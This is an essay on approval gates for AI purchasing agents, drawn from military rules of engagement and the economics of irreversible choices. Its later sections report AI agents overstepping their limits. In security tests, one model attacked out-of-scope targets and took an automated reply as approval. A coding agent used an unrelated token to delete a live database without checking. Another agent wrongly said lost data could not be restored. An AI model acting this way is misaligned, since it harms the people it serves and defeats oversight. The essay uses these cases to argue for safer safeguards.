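The same 2005 document contains a second set of rules, the Standing Rules for the Use of Force, for support to civil authorities, land defence and guard duties within the United States. Under these, a commander needs the Secretary's permission to use any weapon or tactic that the rules don't already approve, whereas abroad he can generally use what the rules leave out. The difference seems reasonable, since a force sent to help American civilians needs less tactical freedom and has more reason to avoid hurting bystanders.

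The purchasing agent should be allowed to send reminders and request a delivery receipt until someone forbids it. If the company's lawyers are negotiating with one supplier, the manager can add a restriction for that supplier alone. The agent should be forbidden to withhold payment, end a contract or cut system access until the manager approves the action.

Actions nobody has classified are harder to handle. The agent may pressure a supplier in a way the manager never considered, such as posting a complaint on an industry forum. The domestic military rule seems the better model for anything that affects another party, but it would be excessive for the agent's own notes and calculations, which the agent can correct without anyone outside the firm noticing. The AM-Bench results support this split. Agents almost never followed unstated restrictions, so a manager who relies on forbidding things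 one by one has to remember every restriction herself.

Navies and scholars of crisis management distinguish "command by negation", in which officers act freely unless a superior countermands them, from "positive command", in which they act only when a superior authorises it. Martins (1994), in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, doubts that the labels help ground troops much, since most missions need a mixture and soldiers mainly need to know the specific exceptions. Likewise, knowing that an agent is "autonomous" or "supervised" does little to help people predict what it will do to a supplier until someone lists which actions need approval.

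### When a label replaces the evidence

Ordinarily, US forces must see an opponent attack or threaten to attack before they can fire in self-defence. Once the appropriate authority declares a force hostile, they may engage its members on sight, except those who are surrendering or are out of action through sickness or wounds. As *Rules of Engagement* puts it, the basis for engagement "shifts from conduct to status". The paragraph on who may make such a declaration is among those the Department of Defense withheld.

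Declaring a force hostile removes a gate, because one decision by higher command replaces a separate judgement about the conduct of each person the troops meet. This makes sense in a war, where waiting for each enemy soldier to show his intentions would get troops killed. It also makes correct identification much more important. Martins points out that soldiers must still apply the ordinary rules to anyone who doesn't fit the description of the hostile force, so misidentifying someone can be fatal.

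US policy moved in this direction in 2025. CBS News reported in February that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had loosened limits on air strikes and raids outside conventional war zones, giving commanders more authority and widening the range of people they could target. In September, US forces began destroying boats that the government suspected of carrying drugs. The administration later told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, a claim that many legal scholars reject. The 2005 rules allowed forces supporting counterdrug operations abroad to use force only in self-defence unless the Secretary of Defense directed otherwise, so a large change in the use of force did not require new standing rules.

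A company can create the equivalent of a declared enemy without noticing. Suppose its purchasing agent may stop payments, refuse deliveries and cut access for any supplier marked "in default" in the company's software. If the agent can apply that label itself, it can remove its own approval gate by updating a record. The harm might begin weeks later, when another program acts on the label without checking the stock records behind it.

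The manager should therefore put the label in the gated class and treat it at least as seriously as the harshest action it unlocks. Giving it an expiry date and limiting it to one contract would help, but she would still be approving actions against the supplier before knowing the circumstances of each one. In an ordinary commercial dispute, the time saved seems unlikely to be worth that risk.

### The U-2 over Cuba

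On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile battery shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Moscow had not approved the shot. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, in *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), and Michael Dobbs, in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), reconstructed the decision from Soviet records and participants' recollections.

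The Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, had told Moscow the day before that he would use his air defences if American aircraft struck Soviet positions. Moscow endorsed this, but a lone reconnaissance aircraft was not a strike. His deputies couldn't reach him as the U-2 crossed the island, and two of them, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, gave the order to fire.

The two generals had inferred much more than they had been told. They expected an American attack very soon. Cuban gunners, on Fidel Castro's orders, had begun firing at low-flying US aircraft that morning, and the U-2 seemed about to leave with photographs of Soviet positions, so it was reasonable to think that their superiors would want the aircraft stopped. But the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, afterwards told Pliyev that his forces had been too hasty, because a settlement was taking shape. Nikita Khrushchev,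 the Soviet leader, had not ordered the shot, and he blamed the Cubans for it in a letter to Castro the next day.

President Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that the United States would attack a missile site if one shot down a U-2. When a Soviet site did so without the required approval from higher command, Kennedy held the attack back. The decision to attack was reserved to him, which allowed him to stop the escalation.

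The shot was an overeager attempt to serve what the generals took to be Moscow's goal. No physical barrier enforced the limit, so the battery would fire on a deputy's order. A lock that prevented launch until the named approver answered would have saved Anderson. But it would also have stopped the battery from firing during a real air raid if Pliyev had been unreachable, which is why military rules exempt self-defence from the approval requirement.

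### Why written rules fail under stress

Grechko and Garbuz were senior officers with time to telephone their commander, but a nineteen-year-old sentry may have only a few seconds. Martins, a US Army lawyer, argues that the army of his day gave such soldiers rules in the wrong form. In what he calls the legislative model, headquarters write rules as if they were statutes, add more for each new operation, expect soldiers to read and interpret them, and prosecute some of those who get it wrong.

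Each part of this process works badly on a battlefield. Rules accumulate because commanders have many reasons to add them and few to delete them. Separate headquarters also word the same principle differently. In Martins's comparison of four infantry units' self-defence rules, one explicitly let a soldier respond to clear signs of an imminent attack, while another mentioned only returning fire. Unlike a taxpayer with a question about deductions, soldiers in infantry units below brigade level had no lawyer readily available.

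Prosecution also had side effects. In 1993, a court-martial convicted an American soldier of negligent homicide for killing a fleeing civilian in Somalia, although a superior later set the conviction aside. A colonel who commanded troops in Somalia reported that some soldiers became reluctant to fire even when someone was shooting at them, and that this reluctance took weeks to overcome.

Martins bases his deepest objection on research finding that working memory holds only five to nine items and that people under stress fall back on familiar patterns. The army usually taught rules of engagement by lecture, although it already knew how to train soldiers with these limits in mind. Soldiers learn to clear a jammed rifle by memorising six steps with the word SPORTS and practising them until they are automatic.

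Under Martins's alternative, the training model, every soldier would learn four default rules with the word RAMP:

- Return fire with aimed fire.
- Anticipate attack, using force first only on clear signs of hostile intent.
- Measure the force used, if time and circumstances permit.
- Protect only human life, and property that the commander has designated, with deadly force.

Soldiers would practise these rules in scenarios based on real incidents, including some that had ended in court. Commanders could still adapt the rules to a mission, for example by declaring a force hostile, but they would be adding to a structure the soldiers already knew.

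Martins based his argument on court records and learning theory. He did not compare soldiers trained in the two ways, so the size of the benefit is unknown, but his main point is now mainstream. The 2020 handbook describes realistic scenarios as much more effective than classroom teaching and notes that a soldier in a crisis won't be able to consult a printed card, but it also says the army had little specific doctrine on how to do the training.

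Only part of this carries over to software. Stress and limited memory don't stop a program from checking each command against a thousand rules. The legislative model therefore works well for the gate itself, where a precise written list that the software consults every time is better than a few memorable principles.

The language model that proposes the actions is more like the soldier. It has to interpret instructions that may overlap or conflict, and it can reason its way out of following them, as Kimi K3 did with the rule against touching locked files. Training and practice might make such lapses rarer, but a principal shouldn't rely on that for gated actions. Martins's complaint about inconsistent wording also applies here. If the purchasing and finance departments each write a rule about withheld payments, one may allow what the other forbids.

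His argument applies most fully to the people who approve the agent's actions. A manager with forty requests waiting and a production line about to stop is under stress, and a twelve-page approval policy won't help her much. She could instead rehearse a few realistic cases before the agent goes live. In one, a supplier might appear to have defaulted when the goods are in another warehouse. Another might repeat the situation Grechko and Garbuz faced, in which the person with authority can't be found, the condition for acting is only partly met, and a deputy is sure of what the boss would want.

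## Hostile acts, self-defence and escalation of force

Because military rules exempt self-defence from approval, someone at the scene has to decide whether an attack has begun or is about to begin. US forces make that decision with three definitions from their 2005 rules, which *Rules of Engagement* sets out:

- A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other designated people and property.
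- Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force against any of them.
- Whether force is imminent depends on all the facts and circumstances that US forces know at the time. People at any level of command may judge it, and imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

The first two terms also cover force, or the threat of force, that directly obstructs a US mission, for example by keeping troops from recovering their own people. A soldier who recognises either one may respond with all necessary means. He should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, but the rules don't require it. His response can be more intense than the attack, as long as its nature, duration and scope don't exceed what is needed to respond decisively.

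### A guess that needs no approval

Witnesses can usually see a hostile act, but a soldier has to infer hostile intent, or what somebody is going to do, from speed, direction, posture or a radio signal. Higher command can restrict the force a unit uses to accomplish its mission but not the force it uses in self-defence, so whether a soldier has to ask before firing can depend on whether he infers hostile intent.

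The purchasing agent in the late-delivery case had to work out what its manager wanted. A soldier under attack knows what his superiors want because they have told him to defend his unit, but he has to guess the other side's intentions, usually with little information and no safe way to ask.

Armies define self-defence differently. Gaston's *When Looks Could Kill* (2017) compares how American, British, French and German forces applied it in Afghanistan, drawing on each country's legal doctrine and more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and outside observers, conducted in 2012 and between 2014 and 2016. American forces treated any sign of hostile intent as grounds for self-defence. The three European forces generally limited self-defence to attacks that were under way or immediately about to happen. They classed force against less direct threats as mission force, which needed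 authorisation.

In British training material that Gaston reprints, someone laying mines on a road that NATO troops were likely to use was committing a hostile act but not yet making an attack, so a soldier could shoot him only under a numbered rule that a commander had activated. By May 2009, the British commander had activated that rule for all land forces in the operation, and units no longer had to apply for it. This was a standing approval, given in advance for a whole kind of action. On patrol, a British soldier with this approval had much the same freedom as an American. But a commander could withdraw the approval, whereas an American unit commander has the right of unit self-defence whatever his superiors prefer. According to Gaston, commands in Afghanistan often restricted the European rules.

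### How the exception grew

Most of the soldiers Gaston interviewed said they had nearly always fired in self-defence or on a sign of hostile intent, although self-defence was supposed to be a narrow exception. Their opponents wore no uniforms and attacked with ambushes and hidden bombs. One senior military lawyer told her that in 2002 he would have looked for a man with a weapon. Later the threat might be someone directing mortar fire by mobile phone, or a car that could be carrying either a bomb or a family. A lawyer attached to one US battalion said his team took one or two calls a day about whether some behaviour counted as hostile.

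Troops treated many kinds of behaviour as hostile. They shot farmers who were digging irrigation ditches because the farmers seemed to be burying bombs. During night raids, they shot people who ran from their houses, on the theory that those people were manoeuvring to attack. Some units were also allowed to fire on people who stood still, watched them and talked on the phone. A British journalist saw American soldiers shoot a man who was crossing a river with a yellow plastic can. Such cans were used both to carry water and to make bombs, but the man was unarmed and had no bomb-making material. Because soldiers could interpret both running and standing still as hostile, civilians had few ways to look harmless.

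The exception also spread to aircraft. For US forces, unit self-defence covers other American troops and designated partners, so a pilot or drone operator can invoke it to protect people far away. In March 2016, a US strike killed an estimated 150 alleged fighters at a training camp in Somalia. The US government justified it as defence against an imminent planned attack on forces affiliated with American troops there.

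The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) traces part of the problem to the wording of the US rules. The clinic objects that the rules define "imminent" only by what it need not mean, and set no limit on how far off an attack may be. Earlier US rules and NATO's rules were narrower. The clinic reviewed public documents and interviewed dozens of current and former military personnel and other experts. Several veterans who had deployed between 2003 and 2011 said they had received little or no training specifically on hostile intent.

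The clinic compiled United Nations counts of civilians killed by US forces and their international and Afghan allies in three kinds of operation that often depend on a judgement about hostile intent.

| Kind of operation in Afghanistan | Civilians killed, 2008–2013 |
|---|---|
| Air strikes | 1,513 |
| Search operations, including night raids (no count for 2008) | 332 |
| Protection of troops, mainly at checkpoints and around convoys | 205 |

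These 2,050 deaths were about 70% of all civilian deaths that the UN attributed to the government's side. The Taliban and other anti-government forces caused most civilian casualties overall. The table also doesn't show how many people died because somebody misread their intentions, and no public report gives that number. A Defense Department study that Gaston cites found that mistaken perceptions of hostile intent were one of the leading causes of civilian casualties. This is stronger evidence because the military was assessing its own conduct.

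Mistakes of this kind are hard to investigate. Lawyers told Gaston that inquiries tend to defer to what the soldier perceived, and the standards for judging his perception are vague. Unlike an officer who exceeds an ordinary restriction, a soldier who mistakes a farmer for a threat may have broken no rule.

Soldiers have serious objections to narrow self-defence rules. One British soldier told Gaston that a narrow exception brings "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags", and another complained of fighting with one hand tied. Narrow rules can endanger civilians too. A human rights investigator described armed gangs in the Central African Republic taunting French troops because they knew the troops could not intervene under their orders. Some European soldiers held back even more than their rules required, for fear of prosecution at home.

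Gaston's interviews explain why soldiers hold this view, but give no count of soldiers who died because they waited. The civilian side of the argument has at least partial figures. The missing count is no reason to dismiss the soldiers' view, because records don't distinguish a death caused by hesitation from any other death in an ambush.

The argument continues over the same text. A revision of the rules was due in 2014, according to the Harvard clinic, but Just Security, a website on national security law, still dates the latest version to 2005. *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) recounts that when Pete Hegseth spoke of "stupid rules of engagement" in 2026, Human Rights Watch replied the same day that such remarks can seem to belittle limits that protect civilians.

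### Two ships in the Persian Gulf

On 17 May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 American sailors. The crew had been tracking the aircraft, but Iraq was not an enemy of the United States and its aircraft often flew in the area. The crew misread the approach, and nobody fired in the ship's defence. The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, concluded that the existing rules had allowed the Stark to defend itself before it was hit.

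The Navy nevertheless revised the rules. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the new version made clear that commanders could act once hostile intent was evident, without waiting to be shot at, and that they had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships and crews.

Fourteen months later, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. A crew member tried to query the unidentified aircraft's transponder, which answers a radar signal with an identifying code. He accidentally misused his console's controls and received the code of a military aircraft on the runway instead. The crew thought the code came from the airliner and concluded that an F-14 fighter was attacking them. They kept believing this even though their equipment showed a very different altitude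 from the one they reported. The ship fired seven minutes after the airliner took off, killing all 290 people on board.

The investigators wrote that one officer had distorted the flow of data in an unconscious attempt to make it "fit a preconceived scenario". They also judged that the captain, Will Rogers, had acted prudently on the information he had, and listed the memory of the Stark among his influences. The revised rules alone do not explain the mistake, since Rogers was already in a gun battle, intelligence had warned of an unusual attack around the Fourth of July, and the airliner had left late. But neither the new rules nor the memory of the Stark helped anyone on the Vincennes tell a fighter from an airliner. A crew that becomes readier to fire without getting better evidence will fail to stop fewer real attacks, as the Stark did, but will fire on more harmless aircraft, as the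 Vincennes did.

Rogers told his superior that he intended to fire, and the superior agreed on condition that Rogers warn the aircraft first. But the superior knew only what the Vincennes had told him, so his consent added no new information. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft with his own equipment and judged it no threat.

The warnings didn't work either. Most went out on a military distress frequency that an airliner could not receive. Those on the civil frequency were addressed to an unidentified Iranian aircraft, described by its speed and position, and the pilots may not have realised that the warnings were meant for them. The crew of the Vincennes saw their silence as another sign of an attack.

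### Escalation of force at a checkpoint

Escalation of force is a sequence of warnings and lesser measures that soldiers try, where time allows, before deadly force. *Rules of Engagement* lists the usual tools for a checkpoint on a road. As a car approaches, a well-planned checkpoint would use them in roughly this order:

1. Signs some distance ahead tell the driver to slow down and prepare to stop.
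2. Barricades narrow the road, so that an ordinary driver has to brake.
3. If the car keeps coming at speed, soldiers call through a loudspeaker and shine a laser pointer or a dazzling light at it.
4. They aim their weapons visibly and fire a warning shot.
5. They try to stop the car itself, for example with a strip of spikes that punctures its tyres.
6. If they conclude that the driver means to attack, they shoot to kill.

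Soldiers can skip steps when an attack is obvious. According to the handbook, the sequence isn't formally part of the Standing Rules, though it arguably follows from the principle that force should be proportionate.

The steps warn the driver, giving him a chance to stop, and show the soldiers something about his intentions. The army first thought mainly of the warning and called the steps "graduated force measures". During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, it also came to value what they showed about a driver's intentions, and Lieutenant Colonel Randall Bagwell renamed the procedure the "threat assessment process" in a 2008 article. A car that weaves slowly between the barricades is probably harmless, while one that smashes through them probably isn't. Such tests are easiest to arrange at a permanent checkpoint. A convoy or foot patrol can't lay out the road in advance, so its soldiers learn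 less from what a driver does.

A good test of intent draws different responses from friends and enemies. In January 1989, two US Navy fighters met two Libyan MiG-23s over the Mediterranean. The American pilots turned away five times, and each time the Libyans turned back towards them, after which the lead American pilot decided to fire. Aircraft that were just passing would have had little reason to match five turns. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the lead pilot took more care than the rules required, partly because he was far enough away to do so.

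Escalation of force isn't an approval gate, because no outside approver takes part. The soldier who gives the warning also interprets the response and fires the shot, and he may be afraid for his life. Soldiers at a checkpoint also treat a driver's failure to respond as a reason to shoot, whereas an agent at an approval gate doesn't act if its principal doesn't answer.

That makes misunderstood warnings dangerous. A US commander who had worked at NATO's headquarters in Afghanistan told Gaston about cases in which soldiers fired on a speeding car and then found that it was taking a pregnant woman to hospital. The soldiers had followed their rules, but the result was something "no one wanted to happen". Annia Ciezadlo, an American reporter in Baghdad, wrote in the *Christian Science Monitor* in 2005 that her Iraqi drivers had often sped up at checkpoints because they thought the frightened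 soldiers screaming at them in English wanted them to leave.

In 2010, troops asked General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, about civilian casualties. He said that they had shot "an amazing number of people" and that, to his knowledge, none had proved to be a threat, Richard Oppel reported in the *New York Times*.

Arithmetic helps explain how careful soldiers could get such results. Suppose that one approaching driver in 1,000 is an attacker, that attackers ignore a warning 95% of the time, and that innocent drivers miss or misunderstand it only 2% of the time. Innocent drivers still make up nearly all of those who don't heed the warning, because they far outnumber attackers.

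| What the soldiers have seen | Chance that the driver is an attacker |
|---|---|
| A car approaching | 0.1% |
| The driver ignored one warning | 4.5% |
| The driver ignored a second warning, which innocent drivers again miss only 2% of the time | 69% |
| The driver ignored a second warning, which half of the innocent drivers who missed the first also miss | 8% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the second warning fails for the same reason as the first. Someone who doesn't understand a shouted order in English won't understand a louder one, but can understand a barricade without knowing English. If a soldier gives three warnings that all depend on the same language or the same frequency, he learns little more than he would have from one, though he may feel that he has been very patient.

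These measures can still save lives. Civilian deaths in the UN's category for checkpoints and convoys fell from 45 in 2010 to 14 in 2012, and the Harvard clinic credits new instructions from senior commanders with part of the wider improvement. But deaths rose again to 31 in 2013. The fighting was also changing throughout, so we can't tell from the figures how much any one procedure contributed.

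### Warnings under water

During the Cuban missile crisis, US Navy ships dropped practice depth charges to signal Soviet submarines near the blockade line to surface and identify themselves. Each charge held about as much explosive as a hand grenade, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara assured President Kennedy that the charges could hit a submarine without damaging it. Washington sent Moscow a description of the signals, but Soviet submarine captains later said that nobody had passed it on to them.

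On 27 October 1962, the day the U-2 was shot down, American destroyers dropped such charges around the submarine B-59. The submarine had been out of contact with Moscow, its batteries were low, and the heat on board was extreme. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after talking to Vasili Arkhipov, a more senior officer who was travelling with them, and the submarine surfaced.

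Other Soviet veterans have disputed parts of this story. Arkhipov said the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low and fired past it, and Savitsky again took this for an attack. Nobody can establish how close Savitsky came to using the torpedo. But in both versions, the Americans meant to signal or intimidate, and a captain with a nuclear weapon thought they were trying to sink his submarine.

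The sender meant the charges as a warning, but the receiver was likely to read them as an attack. A principal deciding which of an agent's actions need approval should go by the receiver's likely reading. The counterpart can't see why the agent acted, so it responds to what the action looks like, and that response can start a conflict. An agent's account of its purpose is also poor protection, because an overeager agent nearly always has a respectable purpose.

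The test should be how a reasonable counterpart would read the action, given what that counterpart knows and has reason to fear. A very suspicious supplier may take offence at a polite reminder, and if the test were the receiver's own reading, that suspicion could force the manager to approve every email. A reasonable submarine captain who had never heard of the signals could well have read explosions against his hull as an attack, but a reasonable supplier won't read a request for a delivery receipt that way. A reasonable counterpart can also read a threat as hostile before anyone carries it out, even though the threat isn't an attack.

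The purpose of an act still matters afterwards, when people assign blame or try to repair the relationship. It also matters to whoever the act affects. An agent that sees something alarming should remember that whoever did it may have meant something quite different, and look for an easy way to find out.

### An agent that thinks it is under attack

Suppose the supplier's account starts downloading hundreds of the manufacturer's technical drawings in the middle of the night. A thief may have stolen the supplier's password, or the supplier's own agent may be copying files for a new production line. The purchasing agent suspects an attack and considers ending the supplier's access, but it normally needs approval from the manager, who is asleep.

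The strongest argument for letting soldiers defend themselves without waiting for approval is that people could die while they wait. That argument mostly doesn't apply to an agent defending a company, because nobody dies if it waits. The agent can also misread the situation as badly as the crew of the Vincennes did, and an exemption that applied whenever it believed it was under attack would make the gate depend on that belief.

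Recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, give a further reason for caution. In September 2026, AISI reported on simulations in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model it tested before public release, was supposed to carry out a security test within set limits. The model completed an attack on software outside those limits in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

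The 29.2% was measured under test conditions and is not a rate for everyday use. No live system was at risk, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) adds that these filters would probably have stopped much of the behaviour, and that the model ran at its maximum reasoning effort in scenarios that another AI model helped to simulate. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

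AISI had earlier found similar behaviour outside a simulation. In 10 of 122 runs of one security exercise, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its filters disabled, took the other two.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. AISI didn't test what agents do when they believe someone is attacking them. But a model that treats an automated message as approval might also treat a night-time download as an attack, and a self-defence exemption based on the model's own judgement would then let it attack without asking anyone.

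It would be safer to exempt particular actions from approval, regardless of what the agent believes. The purchasing agent could be allowed to pause the supplier's account for an hour while it wakes the manager. It would always need approval to end the supplier's access, accuse the supplier of theft or interfere with the supplier's own systems.

Some assumed costs show why a pause is so useful. A completed theft would cost the manufacturer $100,000, wrongly ending the supplier's access would start a dispute costing $50,000, a needless pause would cost $500, and contacting the manager would cost $20. Either ending or pausing access would stop a thief in time, and the manager gives the right answer once she is awake.

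| What the agent does | Expected cost if an attack is 10% likely | Expected cost if an attack is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the account open and asks | $10,020 | $90,020 |
| Ends access at once | $45,000 | $5,000 |
| Pauses the account and asks | $470 | $70 |

If the agent could only ask or cut the supplier off, the right choice would depend on how likely an attack was, which it can't judge well. The pause is best in both columns, because it stops the theft if there is one and does little damage if there isn't.

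A pause can also offend. When the manufacturer suspends an account, the supplier's agent cannot tell whether the suspension will last an hour or is permanent. The purchasing agent should therefore explain at once that it has paused the account because of a security alert, that orders and payments will continue, and when the pause will end. It should also name a person to call.

The same message can serve as a test, as at a checkpoint, if it reaches the right people. If the agent writes only to the account it suspects, a thief can reply that all is well. If it writes to an unattended inbox, the supplier's silence proves nothing, however many messages the agent sends. Phoning a known contact at the supplier is better because it doesn't depend on the possibly stolen password. The contact may confirm that the firm is copying the files or be alarmed to hear of it.

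Some agents will need a broader exemption. An agent that runs a chemical plant may have only seconds to respond when someone tampers with the plant's controls, and people could die while it waits for approval. The soldiers' argument applies almost in full here. Such an agent should be allowed to shut down the plant's equipment without asking, because a needless shutdown would only halt production for a day. It would still need approval to strike back at the computer that seemed to be sending the commands, because that computer may belong to a hospital that the attacker has also broken into.

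## Irreversible actions and coercive actions

An approval gate that checks only for reversibility would let an agent do anything it can take back and require it to ask about the rest. The agent could shut down a chemical plant without asking, because engineers can undo a needless shutdown, but it would need approval to disable a hospital's computer, because the harm might be permanent. This rule would catch many serious mistakes, but it would let through most threats, which an agent can withdraw with a single email and which often start disputes.

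### Four reasons why an action may be hard to undo

Taken literally, nearly everything an agent does is irreversible, since it can't unsend even a reminder. For a gate, an action is irreversible if the principal can't afterwards leave everyone it affected about as well off as they would have been without it. This can happen for four reasons:

- Nothing will restore the loss. If the agent deletes the only copy of a design or emails a trade secret to a competitor, no amount of money brings back the design or the secrecy.
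- Restoring it would cost too much. Engineers might be able to redraw a part from a sample, but only after months of work.
- Somebody else has to agree. Once the manufacturer has ended a contract, it needs the supplier's signature to get the contract back.
- The other party remembers. The manufacturer can release a withheld payment the next morning, but the supplier may ask for cash in advance from then on.

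Backups protect a company's own data, but they don't help when only someone outside the company can reverse an action. Rubrik, a security company, sells a "rewind" tool that rolls back agents' changes to files, databases and settings. But its head of AI said in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

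A loss of trust is the easiest of these to overlook. A program that compares the manufacturer's accounts before and after a brief payment stop will find the same balance owed and paid, and will report no change.

Other people also affect how long an action stays reversible. In the late-delivery case, the manufacturer could have restored the supplier's system access within a minute. But by Friday, doing so would no longer have saved the production slot, because the supplier had given the slot to another customer.

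### What waiting is worth

Even when there is nobody to ask, an irreversible action deserves extra caution if waiting would bring new information. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop wild land, and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Quasi-option value is the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by waiting.

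Suppose a manufacturer owns the moulds for a discontinued part, and scrapping them would save $10,000 a year in storage. There is a 30% chance that an old customer will order the part next year, which would earn $50,000 if the moulds still exist. The firm will know at the start of next year whether the order is coming.

| Plan | This year | Next year, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap the moulds now | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
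| Keep them for both years | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Keep them this year, then scrap them unless the order comes | $0 | $22,000 | $22,000 |

Waiting does better than either of the first two plans because the firm can collect $50,000 if the order comes and still save $10,000 if it doesn't. If the firm compared only those two plans, it would scrap the moulds. The example involves no approval, and waiting does better even if the firm doesn't dislike risk, since the table counts only average amounts of money.

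Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the 1974 model and defines the quasi-option value as

average of the better choice, once the firm knows − better of the two average choices, if it never finds out.

For a firm that still has its moulds next year, this is $22,000 − $15,000 = $7,000. It can never be negative, because a firm with new information can always do what it would have done without that information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, favours measuring how much waiting improves on the best plan that commits the firm today, which gives $22,000 − $20,000 = $2,000. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used the average future benefit and so ignored the chance to learn.

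The result depends on how hard the action is to undo. If a workshop could rebuild the moulds next year for less than about $33,000, the firm should scrap them now. The firm also gains nothing by waiting if it would know no more next year.

In the late-delivery case, the clerk at the second warehouse will eventually book in the parts. The purchasing agent would therefore gain by waiting a day before ending the contract, even if the manager were on a plane and couldn't answer a question.

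Waiting can also have irreversible effects. In the OECD's example of climate policy, a government that delays avoids spending money it can't recover but allows warming it may not be able to reverse. If a supply contract requires complaints within seven days, an agent that stays silent for eight gives up the right to complain, and an approval gate would not catch the omission.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value favoured more conservation but mattered much less than estimating the ordinary values correctly. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more for a year was worth over 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up. The comparison is usually easier for an agent about to delete data, because deleting today instead of next week saves only a few dollars of storage, so even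 a small chance of learning that someone needs the data is worth the wait.

### From reachability to undo buttons

Machine-learning researchers once hoped to give agents a general measure of irreversibility. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability. After an action, their method compares how easily the agent can reach each possible state of its world with how easily it could have reached that state if it had done nothing, and penalises any drop. A robot that breaks a vase to shorten its route can never return to a state in which the vase is whole, so the method penalises it. Alexander Turner and colleagues then proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.

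These methods worked in small simulated worlds, and Turner's group later extended theirs to a larger one. The methods are much harder to apply to a company's affairs, where the reachable states depend on what suppliers, banks and customers will agree to. For agents built on language models, practical work has mostly focused on the surrounding software, which takes snapshots, holds changes for review, or delays deletions.

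### The PocketOS deletion

According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, on 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task on a test version of the system. It ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that PocketOS had created to manage web addresses. It used the token to delete the live data with a single command, which took nine seconds.

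Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version and had not checked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of its actual reasoning, but whatever the agent's reasoning was, nobody had asked it to delete anything.

According to Crane, Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the command deleted them too. The most recent copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

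Railway later recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. But Crane knew none of this when he needed the data, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

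An approval gate that checked only the command could not have determined whether the deletion was reversible. A customer who deleted the same volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the command directly, the deletion took effect immediately. Within days of the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour period to programs, which made the same command reversible.

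The data loss was also easier to reverse for some parties than for others. Railway could restore the data itself, but Crane needed Railway's help. The rental firms had to spend a day on emergency work because their records were missing, and restoring the data later could not give them that time back.

A list of dangerous commands would therefore block some harmless actions and miss some harmful ones. In the clean-up test by Qu and colleagues, the same kind of deletion was harmless for junk files and disastrous for the only copy of the credentials. The agent's own judgment isn't reliable either, because it can underestimate or overestimate the damage. The PocketOS agent wrongly assumed that the damage would stay within the test version. According to IT Brew, an agent made by Replit deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin in July 2025 and wrongly told him that nobody could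 restore it.

Before a deletion, software would do better to check whether there is a recent copy that the same access token can't erase, and whether anyone has successfully restored data from it. A company can also make an action reversible and then stop requiring approval for it. Abdelwahab recommends making destructive steps slow and ensuring that no single click is irreversible. With a 48-hour delay on every deletion, the agent could clean up without interrupting anyone, and only a request to skip the delay would need approval. The delay works only if someone notices the mistake in time, as PocketOS's customers would have done by Saturday morning.

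### What makes an action coercive

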